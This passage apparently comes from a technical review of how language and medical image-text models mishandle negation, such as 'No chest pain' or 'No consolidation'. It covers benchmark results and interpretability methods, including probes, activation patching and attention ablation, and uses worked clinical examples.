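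| Model | Present finding (correct) | The same finding with "No" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 74 | 153 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71 | 153 | 11 |
| MedGemma-27B | 122 | 105 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 147 | 25 | 63 |

The pattern also held on a larger set of 135,754 questions of the same kind, where MedGemma-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the negated option more than 62% of the time. When they reasoned step by step on the 235 questions, their negated choices fell to 122 and 57, respectively. LLaVA-Med, another medical model, made no such errors on these questions.

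Fang and colleagues suggest that the model may identify the right finding but choose its negated form. MedGemma-4B chose one of the two options about the right finding in 227 of 235 questions, or 97%. However, in a version without negated options, where the model chose between the finding that was present and two that were absent, it was right on only 56.67% of questions. If the 97% had come from what it detected in the X-ray, it should have done much better. It may instead have picked whichever finding appeared in two of the options.

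A model could also make these errors while understanding "No". If it failed to detect the consolidation, it could choose "No consolidation" because it believed the phrase to be true. Replacing the X-ray with a written report that clearly states the finding would separate the two explanations. If the model still chose "No consolidation", poor image recognition could not be the cause.

The researchers also wrote a program that changes "No consolidation" to "Consolidation" when the question asks for a present finding. This raised MedGemma-4B's accuracy from 31.49% to 96.60%. But in these questions the correct answer is always the affirmative version of the negated option. Another program could get every question right without an X-ray by choosing the finding that appears twice among the options, so the higher accuracy is not evidence that the first one would help in practice.

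Another 507 questions ask which finding is absent. The expected answer is the name of the finding, such as "Edema" (fluid in the lungs), and "No edema" counts as an error. MedGemma-4B chose the negated option 351 times, and between 283 and 381 times across three rewordings of the question. These results are weaker evidence of confusion, because answering "No edema" also conveys that edema is absent.

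Those three rewordings changed the question. Fang and colleagues also reworded the option "No X", and report that their correction program works again once it can recognise the paraphrases. That result concerns the program's vocabulary, so it doesn't establish whether the models prefer "No X" because of its meaning or the word "No".

### Errors in guidelines and symptom records

Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, asked GPT-4o-mini questions based on clinical guidelines written as ordinary prose. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "no evidence". The model answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, but only 31.6% of those whose correct answer was "no".

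Wang and Chen attribute many of the errors to complex negative wording. In one example, a guideline says that dry needling, a treatment with thin needles, "provides no added benefit" for neck pain when combined with physical therapy, but the model answered "yes" when asked whether it helps. Their basic test gave models only the question, and they don't say whether the guideline passage was included here. If it wasn't, misreading the passage can't explain the error, which may instead have come from a gap in the model's knowledge or a tendency to answer "yes".

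Wang and Chen's results on systematic reviews support this explanation. GPT-4o-mini was again given only the question, and it found 78% of the "yes" answers but 40% of the "no" answers. A similar imbalance therefore occurs even without a negative sentence to misread. When they supplied the abstract of the correct review, overall accuracy rose from 60.3% to 91.6%. They don't give separate figures for "yes" and "no" with the abstract, which would better test whether the model can interpret a negative result.

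The 26 negation inversions in *NSIDDx* are clearer evidence, because the system did have the denials in its input and lost them while translating the symptoms into a standard vocabulary. A diagnostic model that received only the translated record could not recover them. These errors show why a hospital should test the whole system and not just the model that makes the diagnosis, although the count alone doesn't show how common such errors are.

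### Where the results agree, conflict and leave gaps

In the labelling studies, good models recognise most explicit denials in ordinary wording. The lower scores on the other tests don't contradict this, because MedEinst and MamaBench mostly change other details, CXR-ContraBench also depends on reading an X-ray, and GPT-4o-mini may not have seen the guideline it was asked about. *NSIDDx* does conflict with the labelling results, but it used a different system on a different task, and even a small error rate can produce 26 errors in enough records.

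The studies disagree about whether more capable models are safer. Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models stick more strongly to their first diagnosis, and GPT-5 does have a higher trap rate than the much weaker Lingshu-7B. But Lingshu-7B often avoids the trap by giving a third, wrong diagnosis, and it switches to the correct one in only 21% of cases, compared with 29% for GPT-5. On MamaBench, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have about half the trap rate of GLM-5, the weakest model there. In the X-ray test, MedGemma-27B chose negated options less often than MedGemma-4B, but still did so in 45% of the questions. More capable models seem to do better in some of these tests, but they are still not reliable.

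The newest models these studies cover include GPT-5.3 Chat, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6-Plus for labelling, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for paired diagnoses, and MedGemma and Qwen2.5-VL for X-rays. GPT-5.3 Chat labelled denied findings well but didn't have to diagnose from them, while GPT-5.4 made diagnoses from cases that weren't designed to test denials. Neither result shows whether the model would give the 58-year-old man a lower risk of acute coronary syndrome because his note says "No chest pain."

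## Checking inside the model with probes and activation patching

A model can correctly label a finding as denied and still ignore the denial in a diagnosis. An experimenter who has the model's weights can look for where this happens. Probes test whether the model's internal vectors can be used to tell if a finding is affirmed or denied, and activation patching tests whether replacing those vectors changes the output. Outsiders can't use either method on a model that a company offers only through an online service.

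### Training a probe at the words "chest pain"

A language model processes a note in layers. Each layer computes a new vector for each token, and small units called attention heads bring in information from other tokens. By the middle layers, the vector at "pain" can therefore contain information about the "No" before it.

To train a probe, the experimenter collects notes that mention chest pain, half of them affirming it and half denying it, so that always answering "absent" is right only half the time. The experimenter runs each note through the model, saves the vector **h** at "pain" from one layer, and fits a small classifier such as

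*P*(absent) = sigmoid(**w** · **h** + *b*).

Training adjusts only the weights **w** and the constant *b*, so the language model does not change. The experimenter then tests the probe on notes from other patients and repeats the procedure at every layer. If accuracy rose from 50% at the first layer to 98% at the sixth, polarity would have become readable at the word "pain" between those layers.

However, a probe can score well by detecting only the negation cue. The table compares the correct labels with those of a probe that predicts "absent" whenever it detects a trace of "no".

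| Ending of the note | Correct label | Label from a "no" detector |
|---|---|---|
| "Chest pain." | Present | Present |
| "No chest pain." | Absent | Absent |
| "No fever. Chest pain." | Present | Absent |
| "No increase in chest pain." | Present | Absent |
| "Denies chest pain." | Absent | Present |

The "no" detector is always right on the first two endings and always wrong on the other three, so a convincing test of polarity needs all five kinds. Word order also matters. A generative model processes text from left to right, so its vector at "pain" in "Chest pain. No fever." can't contain any information about the later "No". A probe would label that ending correctly without having to determine what the "No" applies to, so the table puts the fever first.

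### Traces of "not" and of ordinary words

Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024), in *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether the scope of a negation affects token vectors. They gave a classifier the vector of one random token and had it predict whether "not" appeared elsewhere in the sentence. Across two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, the classifiers were right 72% to 77% of the time, where chance is 50%.

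They then compared tokens inside and outside the scope of "not" at the same distance from it, because tokens inside the scope tend to be closer and closeness alone makes the prediction easier. Predictions from tokens inside the scope were still 2.6 to 3.5 percentage points better.

The study's own control weakens this apparent evidence that the models represent scope. Kletz and colleagues repeated the test on the larger RoBERTa with "house", "often", "big" and "wrote" in place of "not". These words have no negation scope, so they compared tokens in the same clause as the word with tokens outside it. Being in the same clause helped by 4.7, 5.5, 1.1 and 3.3 points, against 2.6 points for being in the scope of "not" in that model. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the study defined scope a little more narrowly than a clause. Still, a token's vector seems to carry traces of many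 words in its clause, and "not" may be just one of them.

A second test measured more directly how negation affects a sentence. English allows "Sam didn't find any books" but not "Sam found any books". The researchers hid words like "any" and "some" and trained classifiers to predict from a neighbouring vector which kind was missing. Vectors inside the scope of "not" again gave better predictions, by 8.7 points in the larger RoBERTa but only 1.4 in the smaller one. The models therefore seem to encode some grammatical effects of "not", but to very different degrees.

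For chest pain, an experimenter could add a similar control by training another probe at "pain" to detect a clinically irrelevant word such as "today". If that probe did as well as the one for "no", detecting "no" at "pain" would not be evidence that the model treats negation differently from other words.

### Why readable polarity may go unused

Model C, the invented model that neglects "No" when the note names nitroglycerin, shows how a probe can mislead. Suppose it is a generative model and the note reads "No chest pain. Started on nitroglycerin." The drug name comes after "pain", so it can't affect the vector at "pain", and a probe there would give the same answer if the drug were loratadine. Yet deleting "No" shifts the log-odds by 3.1 with loratadine and by only 0.2 with nitroglycerin. The probe can therefore read the polarity equally well in both notes, even though the model barely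 uses it in the nitroglycerin note.

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) was an early study that went beyond probes. Its dataset, MoNLI, has 2,678 examples that test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. For example, if children are not holding plants, then they are not holding flowers. Without the "not", the inference runs from flowers to plants. BERT, trained on an ordinary inference dataset, got 94.4% of the examples without "not" right but only 2.2% of those with it, so it was answering almost as if the "not" weren't there. After extra training on negated examples, it scored 90.0% on negated examples with new word pairs.

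A model could solve these examples by first working out which of the two words is more general, then reversing its answer if the sentence contains "not". Geiger and colleagues trained probes to read the relation between the words at 36 places in the retrained BERT. They also trained probes on random labels, because a probe that can learn random labels may have memorised its examples. Judged against this control, the probes could read the relation at 34 of the 36 places, which is little evidence of where the model uses it.

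The researchers then swapped vectors between examples. For instance, they could take the vector at "elms" from an example about trees and elms and insert it at "dogs" in an example about pugs and dogs. Elms are a kind of tree, but dogs are the more general category in their pair, so the swap should reverse the model's answer. If both examples had the same relation, the swap should not change the answer. The researchers made about 7 million swaps at one place in the third layer, covering every pair of examples, and searched for groups of examples in which every swap had the expected effect.

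The largest group had 98 examples, under 4% of the dataset, and the next three had 63, 47 and 37. Groups of this size would be extremely unlikely if the swaps had random effects, so the vector at that place does play a part in the model's reasoning for some examples. The search covered only one place in full, so the true share may be larger. Still, the probes could read the relation almost everywhere, while the swaps confirmed its expected use only in small groups. The swaps tested the relation between the two words, not the word "not" itself.

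### Activation patching on "chest pain" and "no chest pain"

Activation patching applies the same idea to a pair of texts that differ only in the cue. The two texts should have the same number of tokens so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. "Has chest pain." and "No chest pain." fit this requirement better than "Chest pain." does. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the note ending in "Has chest pain." and save its internal values.
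2. Run it on the note ending in "No chest pain." and record the estimate.
3. Run the second note again, but at one layer and one position, such as "pain", replace the vector with the one saved from the first note. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual.
4. Measure how far the estimate has moved towards that of the first note.

The usual measure is the share of the difference that the patch restores:

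share = (patched − denied) / (affirmed − denied).

Suppose Model A, the invented model that applies "no" correctly, gives log-odds of 0.5 for the affirmed note and −2.6 for the denied one. If the patch at "pain" raises the denied note's log-odds to −0.4, it restores (−0.4 + 2.6)/3.1, or about 71% of the difference. Most of the effect of "No" on the estimate would then pass through the vector at "pain" in that layer.

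Two patches restore 100% in any generative model, so they are uninformative. One replaces the vector for "No" with that for "Has" before the first layer, which is equivalent to editing the note. The other replaces the vector at the final position after the last layer, from which the model computes its answer. Patches between these two are more useful, and can distinguish models that respond identically to every edit of the note. If a model combines "no" with "chest pain" early on, a patch at "pain" in the middle layers should change the estimate a lot. If it keeps the two separate until the end, the same patch should have little effect, because the original "No" is still in its own position.

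A patch also needs a control for whatever else the vector encodes. Copying the vector at "pain" from another patient's denial of chest pain should barely change the estimate. If it raises the estimate as much as a vector from a note that affirms chest pain, the effect doesn't come from polarity.

### When the output moves the right way but the answer is wrong

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed study of negation with such methods in *How Language Models Process Negation*. They wrote 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". For each pair, they compared the model's scores for two answers, here "frog" and "dog". They tested six base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions.

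They measured accuracy, the share of prompts for which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one. They also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which "not" shifts the balance between the answers in the right direction, however slightly. Suppose "frog" leads "dog" by 5 in log-probability after "indeed" and by 1 after "not". The balance has moved 4 towards "dog", so the pair counts as sensitive, but "frog" still leads, so the answer after "not" is wrong.

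| Model | Sensitivity | Negated prompts correct | Correct with late attention switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 97.4% | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 96.0% | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 95.2% | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 97.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 95.1% | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 97.8% | 54.0% | 68.7% |

All six models answered more than 91% of the prompts without "not" correctly. The last column comes from an ablation, an experiment that switches off part of the model. From a chosen layer onwards, Zhou and colleagues stopped the final position from using information from any token except itself and the first. Accuracy on negated prompts rose in every model. They conclude that attention in the later layers promotes words that commonly go with "amphibian", such as "frog", and overrides the correct handling of "not" in earlier layers.

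The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because the table gives the best result across all layers and the researchers chose that layer using the same prompts. Even then, the model got about a third of the negated prompts wrong. The low starting accuracy also depends partly on which two words the researchers compared. In a later experiment, they averaged the scores of several right and several wrong answers, and accuracy on negated prompts improved greatly.

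For the man with suspected heart trouble, the same gap could come from estimates of 0.70 with "Chest pain." and 0.60 with "No chest pain." Deleting "No" raises the estimate, so the model passes a test of direction. But if the hospital admits everyone above 0.50, he is admitted either way. If only 20% of patients with notes like his turn out to have the syndrome, 0.60 is also far too high. A test that measures only the shift would miss both problems.

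### Building "not amphibian" or suppressing "amphibian"

A model could handle "not amphibian" by suppression or by construction. In suppression, it starts from animals in general and makes amphibians less likely answers. In construction, it forms a representation of "not amphibian" and uses it to promote suitable answers such as mammals. Zhou and colleagues looked for both in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

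A probe on the vector at the negated word could tell whether "not" was in the prompt, with almost perfect accuracy by the fourth layer. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the words "indeed" and "not", so this result shows only that the cue has reached the negated word. Patching then showed where the model's answers depend on that information. In Llama, replacing attention's output at the final position around layer 14 with values from the "indeed" prompt often turned right answers into wrong ones. Switching off attention around layer 17 improved accuracy.

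To find out what attention was bringing to the final position, the researchers used a technique called the logit lens to convert its output into scores for words. When the prompt contained "not gas", the promoted words included "solid". For "not in Asia" they included "America", and for "not located near the ocean", "inland". Another language model checked the ten most promoted words in each of nine layers and found at least one that fitted the negated phrase in over 80% of prompts. Among the most suppressed words, it found one related to the original phrase in just over 30% of prompts. The researchers conclude that the models both construct the negated meaning and suppress the original one, but rely more on construction.

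The gap between 80% and 30% favours construction, though the 80% is a lenient count because one suitable word among as many as 90 is enough. "Solid" might well appear near "gas" without any negation. Running the same count on the "indeed" prompts would show how often a suitable word appears by chance.

The distinction between suppression and construction matters for denied symptoms. If a diagnostic model only suppressed chest pain, "No chest pain." should give the same estimate as a note that doesn't mention chest pain. In Model A, the denial lowers the log-odds to −2.6, below the −2.0 of the note that doesn't mention chest pain, so suppression alone wouldn't explain the output. Explaining it would require something like construction, in which the model forms a state that represents the absence of pain and counts against the syndrome.

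### Repeating "Madrid"

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) give a different account of why models fail. Their benchmark, published in October 2026, contains 105,048 pairs of questions on facts, reasoning and images, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" They counted how often a model that answered the original question correctly gave a different answer to the negated one.

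The answer changed in 28.9% to 62.6% of cases, depending on the model. Recent commercial models fell within this range, at 48.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 60.3% for Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.6 Luna therefore repeated its original answer, such as "Madrid", about half the time. Across the open models, repetition was more common when the model had been more confident in the original answer. When models changed their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right type, such as another city.

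Yoon and colleagues examined the internal workings of four open models, chiefly Gemma 3-12B. Patching showed that "not" affected the final position mainly through its effect on words like "the capital of", with little direct effect. Some attention heads that normally draw on "Spain" to retrieve "Madrid" drew on it less after "not". Certain neurons also promoted a default city, such as "Paris", which tended to stay the same whatever the original answer was. A model that works this way never uses "Madrid" to determine what to exclude, so it is especially likely to repeat the original answer when that answer is also its default.

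Both studies find that models weaken the original answer and promote others, but they explain the failures differently. Zhou's group attributes them to a separate shortcut in the later layers that overrides correct processing of "not". Yoon and colleagues attribute them to weak processing of "not", having found the same changes in failures as in successes, but smaller. One attention head reduced its attention to words like "Spain" from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed.

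Weak suppression seems to be only part of the cause of these failures. When the researchers tried to repair them by removing what the selected heads took from words like "Spain", the model still repeated the original answer in 94.9% of the failed cases. Doubling the changes in the selected neurons reduced this share to 58.6%. Those neurons promote alternatives, so a weak or badly chosen alternative may matter more than the heads' failure to suppress the original answer.

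The two accounts may also describe different tasks. Finding an animal that isn't an amphibian requires some idea of what else an animal can be, which favours construction. Almost any city correctly answers the question about Spain, so a standing preference for "Paris" is usually enough.

### Why Spain's capital differs from an absent symptom

The 48.0% doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Luna misreads about half of all denied symptoms. To answer "What is not the capital of Spain?", the model has to replace "Madrid" with another answer. When it reads "No chest pain.", it doesn't need to come up with another symptom, only to use the denial as evidence.

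The benchmark's measure would also count some correct responses as failures. Repeating "Madrid" is always an error, but a model can rightly keep its diagnosis after a patient denies a symptom and only lower the probability.

The question about Spain is also unusual, so a model might treat the "not" as a mistake and answer the question people usually ask. "No chest pain" is among the most common phrases in medical records, so models may handle it better.

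The models evidently repeat their answers even when the facts appear only in the text, like the man's symptoms in his note, and weren't learned in training, as "Madrid" was. Part of the benchmark supplies invented documents and asks about people in them. On one such set, the answer changed in only 31.6% of cases for GPT-5.6 Luna and 34.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.

The link with confidence may carry over to diagnosis. If "not" shifts an answer less when the model strongly favours it, "No chest pain." might have too little effect in a note full of other signs of a heart attack. An experimenter could test this by measuring the interaction between "no" and "chest pain", again in log-odds, in notes with weak and strong evidence of a heart attack.

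### Heads with opposite effects on two datasets

Patching can identify a small group of heads that seem to handle negation, but their role may change with the text. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, studied the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. They compared the log-probability of the same target word after an affirmative and a negated beginning:

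score = log *P*(word after the affirmative) − log *P*(word after the negated).

Activation patching on sentences about what someone can or cannot do pointed to a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6. Switching those heads off raised the average score on sentences from the same template, while switching off random heads had little effect. On xNot360, a public set of more natural sentence pairs, switching off the same heads lowered the score from 0.762 to 0.755.

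That second change is less than 1% of the original score, so it is weak evidence that the heads have the opposite effect on natural text. It does show that a clear effect on template sentences may almost vanish on other text. The same could happen with heads found using only "Has chest pain." and "No chest pain.", so an experimenter would need to test them again on real notes and with other negation cues.

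It is less clear whether the heads help or hurt. Al Mofael and colleagues treat a lower score as better handling of negation. By that rule, switching the heads off made GPT-2 slightly better on xNot360, but they suggest in their discussion that it made the model slightly worse. The rule is also doubtful for some sentences. A model that handles "not" correctly should assign the target word "France" a lower probability after "Paris is not the capital of" than after "Paris is the capital of". That gives a positive score, which they count as a failure.

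### Tracing "no edema" in an image-text model

Medical researchers have applied these methods to models that match X-rays with captions. Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026), in *NAST*, first built a test, MedNeg-Bench, from 6,965 chest X-ray studies. It describes the same X-ray in two ways, such as "No pneumonia is seen" and "Aerated alveoli are seen" (air-filled lungs). All seven medical models they tested were less accurate with the negated wording.

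They then traced negation through the text encoder of CLIP, a general image-text model, using captions such as "severe edema" and "no edema". For an X-ray that matched one caption, they processed that caption while replacing single vectors with vectors from the other caption, and measured how much of the difference between the captions' matching scores disappeared. The effect was largest in layers 0 to 3, dropped sharply at layer 4 and partly returned in later layers at the token that marks the end of the text.

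Abbasi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model processes negation mostly in its early layers. But almost any one-word change could produce a similar pattern, because replacing an early vector at the changed word is nearly the same as replacing the word, and CLIP computes its matching score from the end marker. Tracing "severe edema" against "mild edema" would show whether negation differs from an ordinary change of adjective. It would also help address the problem that "severe" and "no" differ in more than polarity.

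They used the traces to decide how strongly to retrain each layer, a method they call NAST. On MedNeg-Bench, NAST reduced the gap between affirmative and negated wording from 15.4 percentage points to 2.8, compared with 9.8 after standard retraining. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the traces, because standard retraining also left out one type of training example. A better control would use the same training data as NAST but weight the layers at random.

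### Patching creates unnatural states

Patching avoids text that no doctor would write, but it can still produce out-of-distribution activations. After a patch at "pain", the vector there comes from a note about a man with chest pain, while the vector at "No" still comes from a note about a man without it. No real note produces this combination, and the later layers may respond to it in ways they otherwise never would. Setting a head's output to zero, as the GPT-2 study did, can take the model even further from normal operation.

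Zhou and colleagues designed their ablation with this in mind. In their six models, the final position already gave 64% to 80% of its attention to itself and the first token, so restricting its attention to those two positions should disturb the model less than more drastic methods would. But that figure is an average over all heads. The heads that matter for negation probably attend more to other words, so the restriction changes them more.

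The controls in the GPT-2 study only partly address whether patching disrupts the model. Copying a run's own values back into it changed nothing, which shows that the software worked, but those values already matched the rest of the run. Switching off random heads shows that not every disturbance has the same effect. An experimenter can test for disruption from conflicting values by patching in both directions, from "Has chest pain." to "No chest pain." and back. If one patch raises the estimate and the other lowers it by a similar amount, disruption is a less likely explanation, because damage alone would probably push the estimate the same way both times.

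A patch that has no effect is also ambiguous, because several heads may carry the same information and replacing one leaves that information in the others. Zhou and colleagues therefore patched several neighbouring layers at once.

### What a study of a clinical text model would need

None of these experiments traces a denied symptom through a text-only model that diagnoses from clinical notes, and nobody appears to have published one that does. Jordan and Shetty's attempt to erase chest pain from a model's vectors didn't test whether the model distinguishes reported chest pain from denied chest pain. The findings about frogs and Madrid are therefore only hypotheses when applied to clinical models.

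Open models such as MedGemma or a hospital's own version of BERT would allow a direct test. The experimenter could start with notes the model failed on in the behavioural test and look for the stage at which the denial stops affecting the estimate. Model C would be a good case, because its processing of the nitroglycerin and loratadine notes differs only after the word "pain".

Suppose patching the loratadine notes identifies a few heads that carry the polarity from "pain" to the final position. The experimenter could copy those heads' outputs from the loratadine notes into the matching nitroglycerin notes, once for "Has chest pain." and once for "No chest pain." If the difference between the two estimates grew from 0.2 towards 3.1, the drug name had been stopping the heads from passing on the polarity. If it stayed at 0.2, the problem would probably be in how later parts of the model use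 those outputs.
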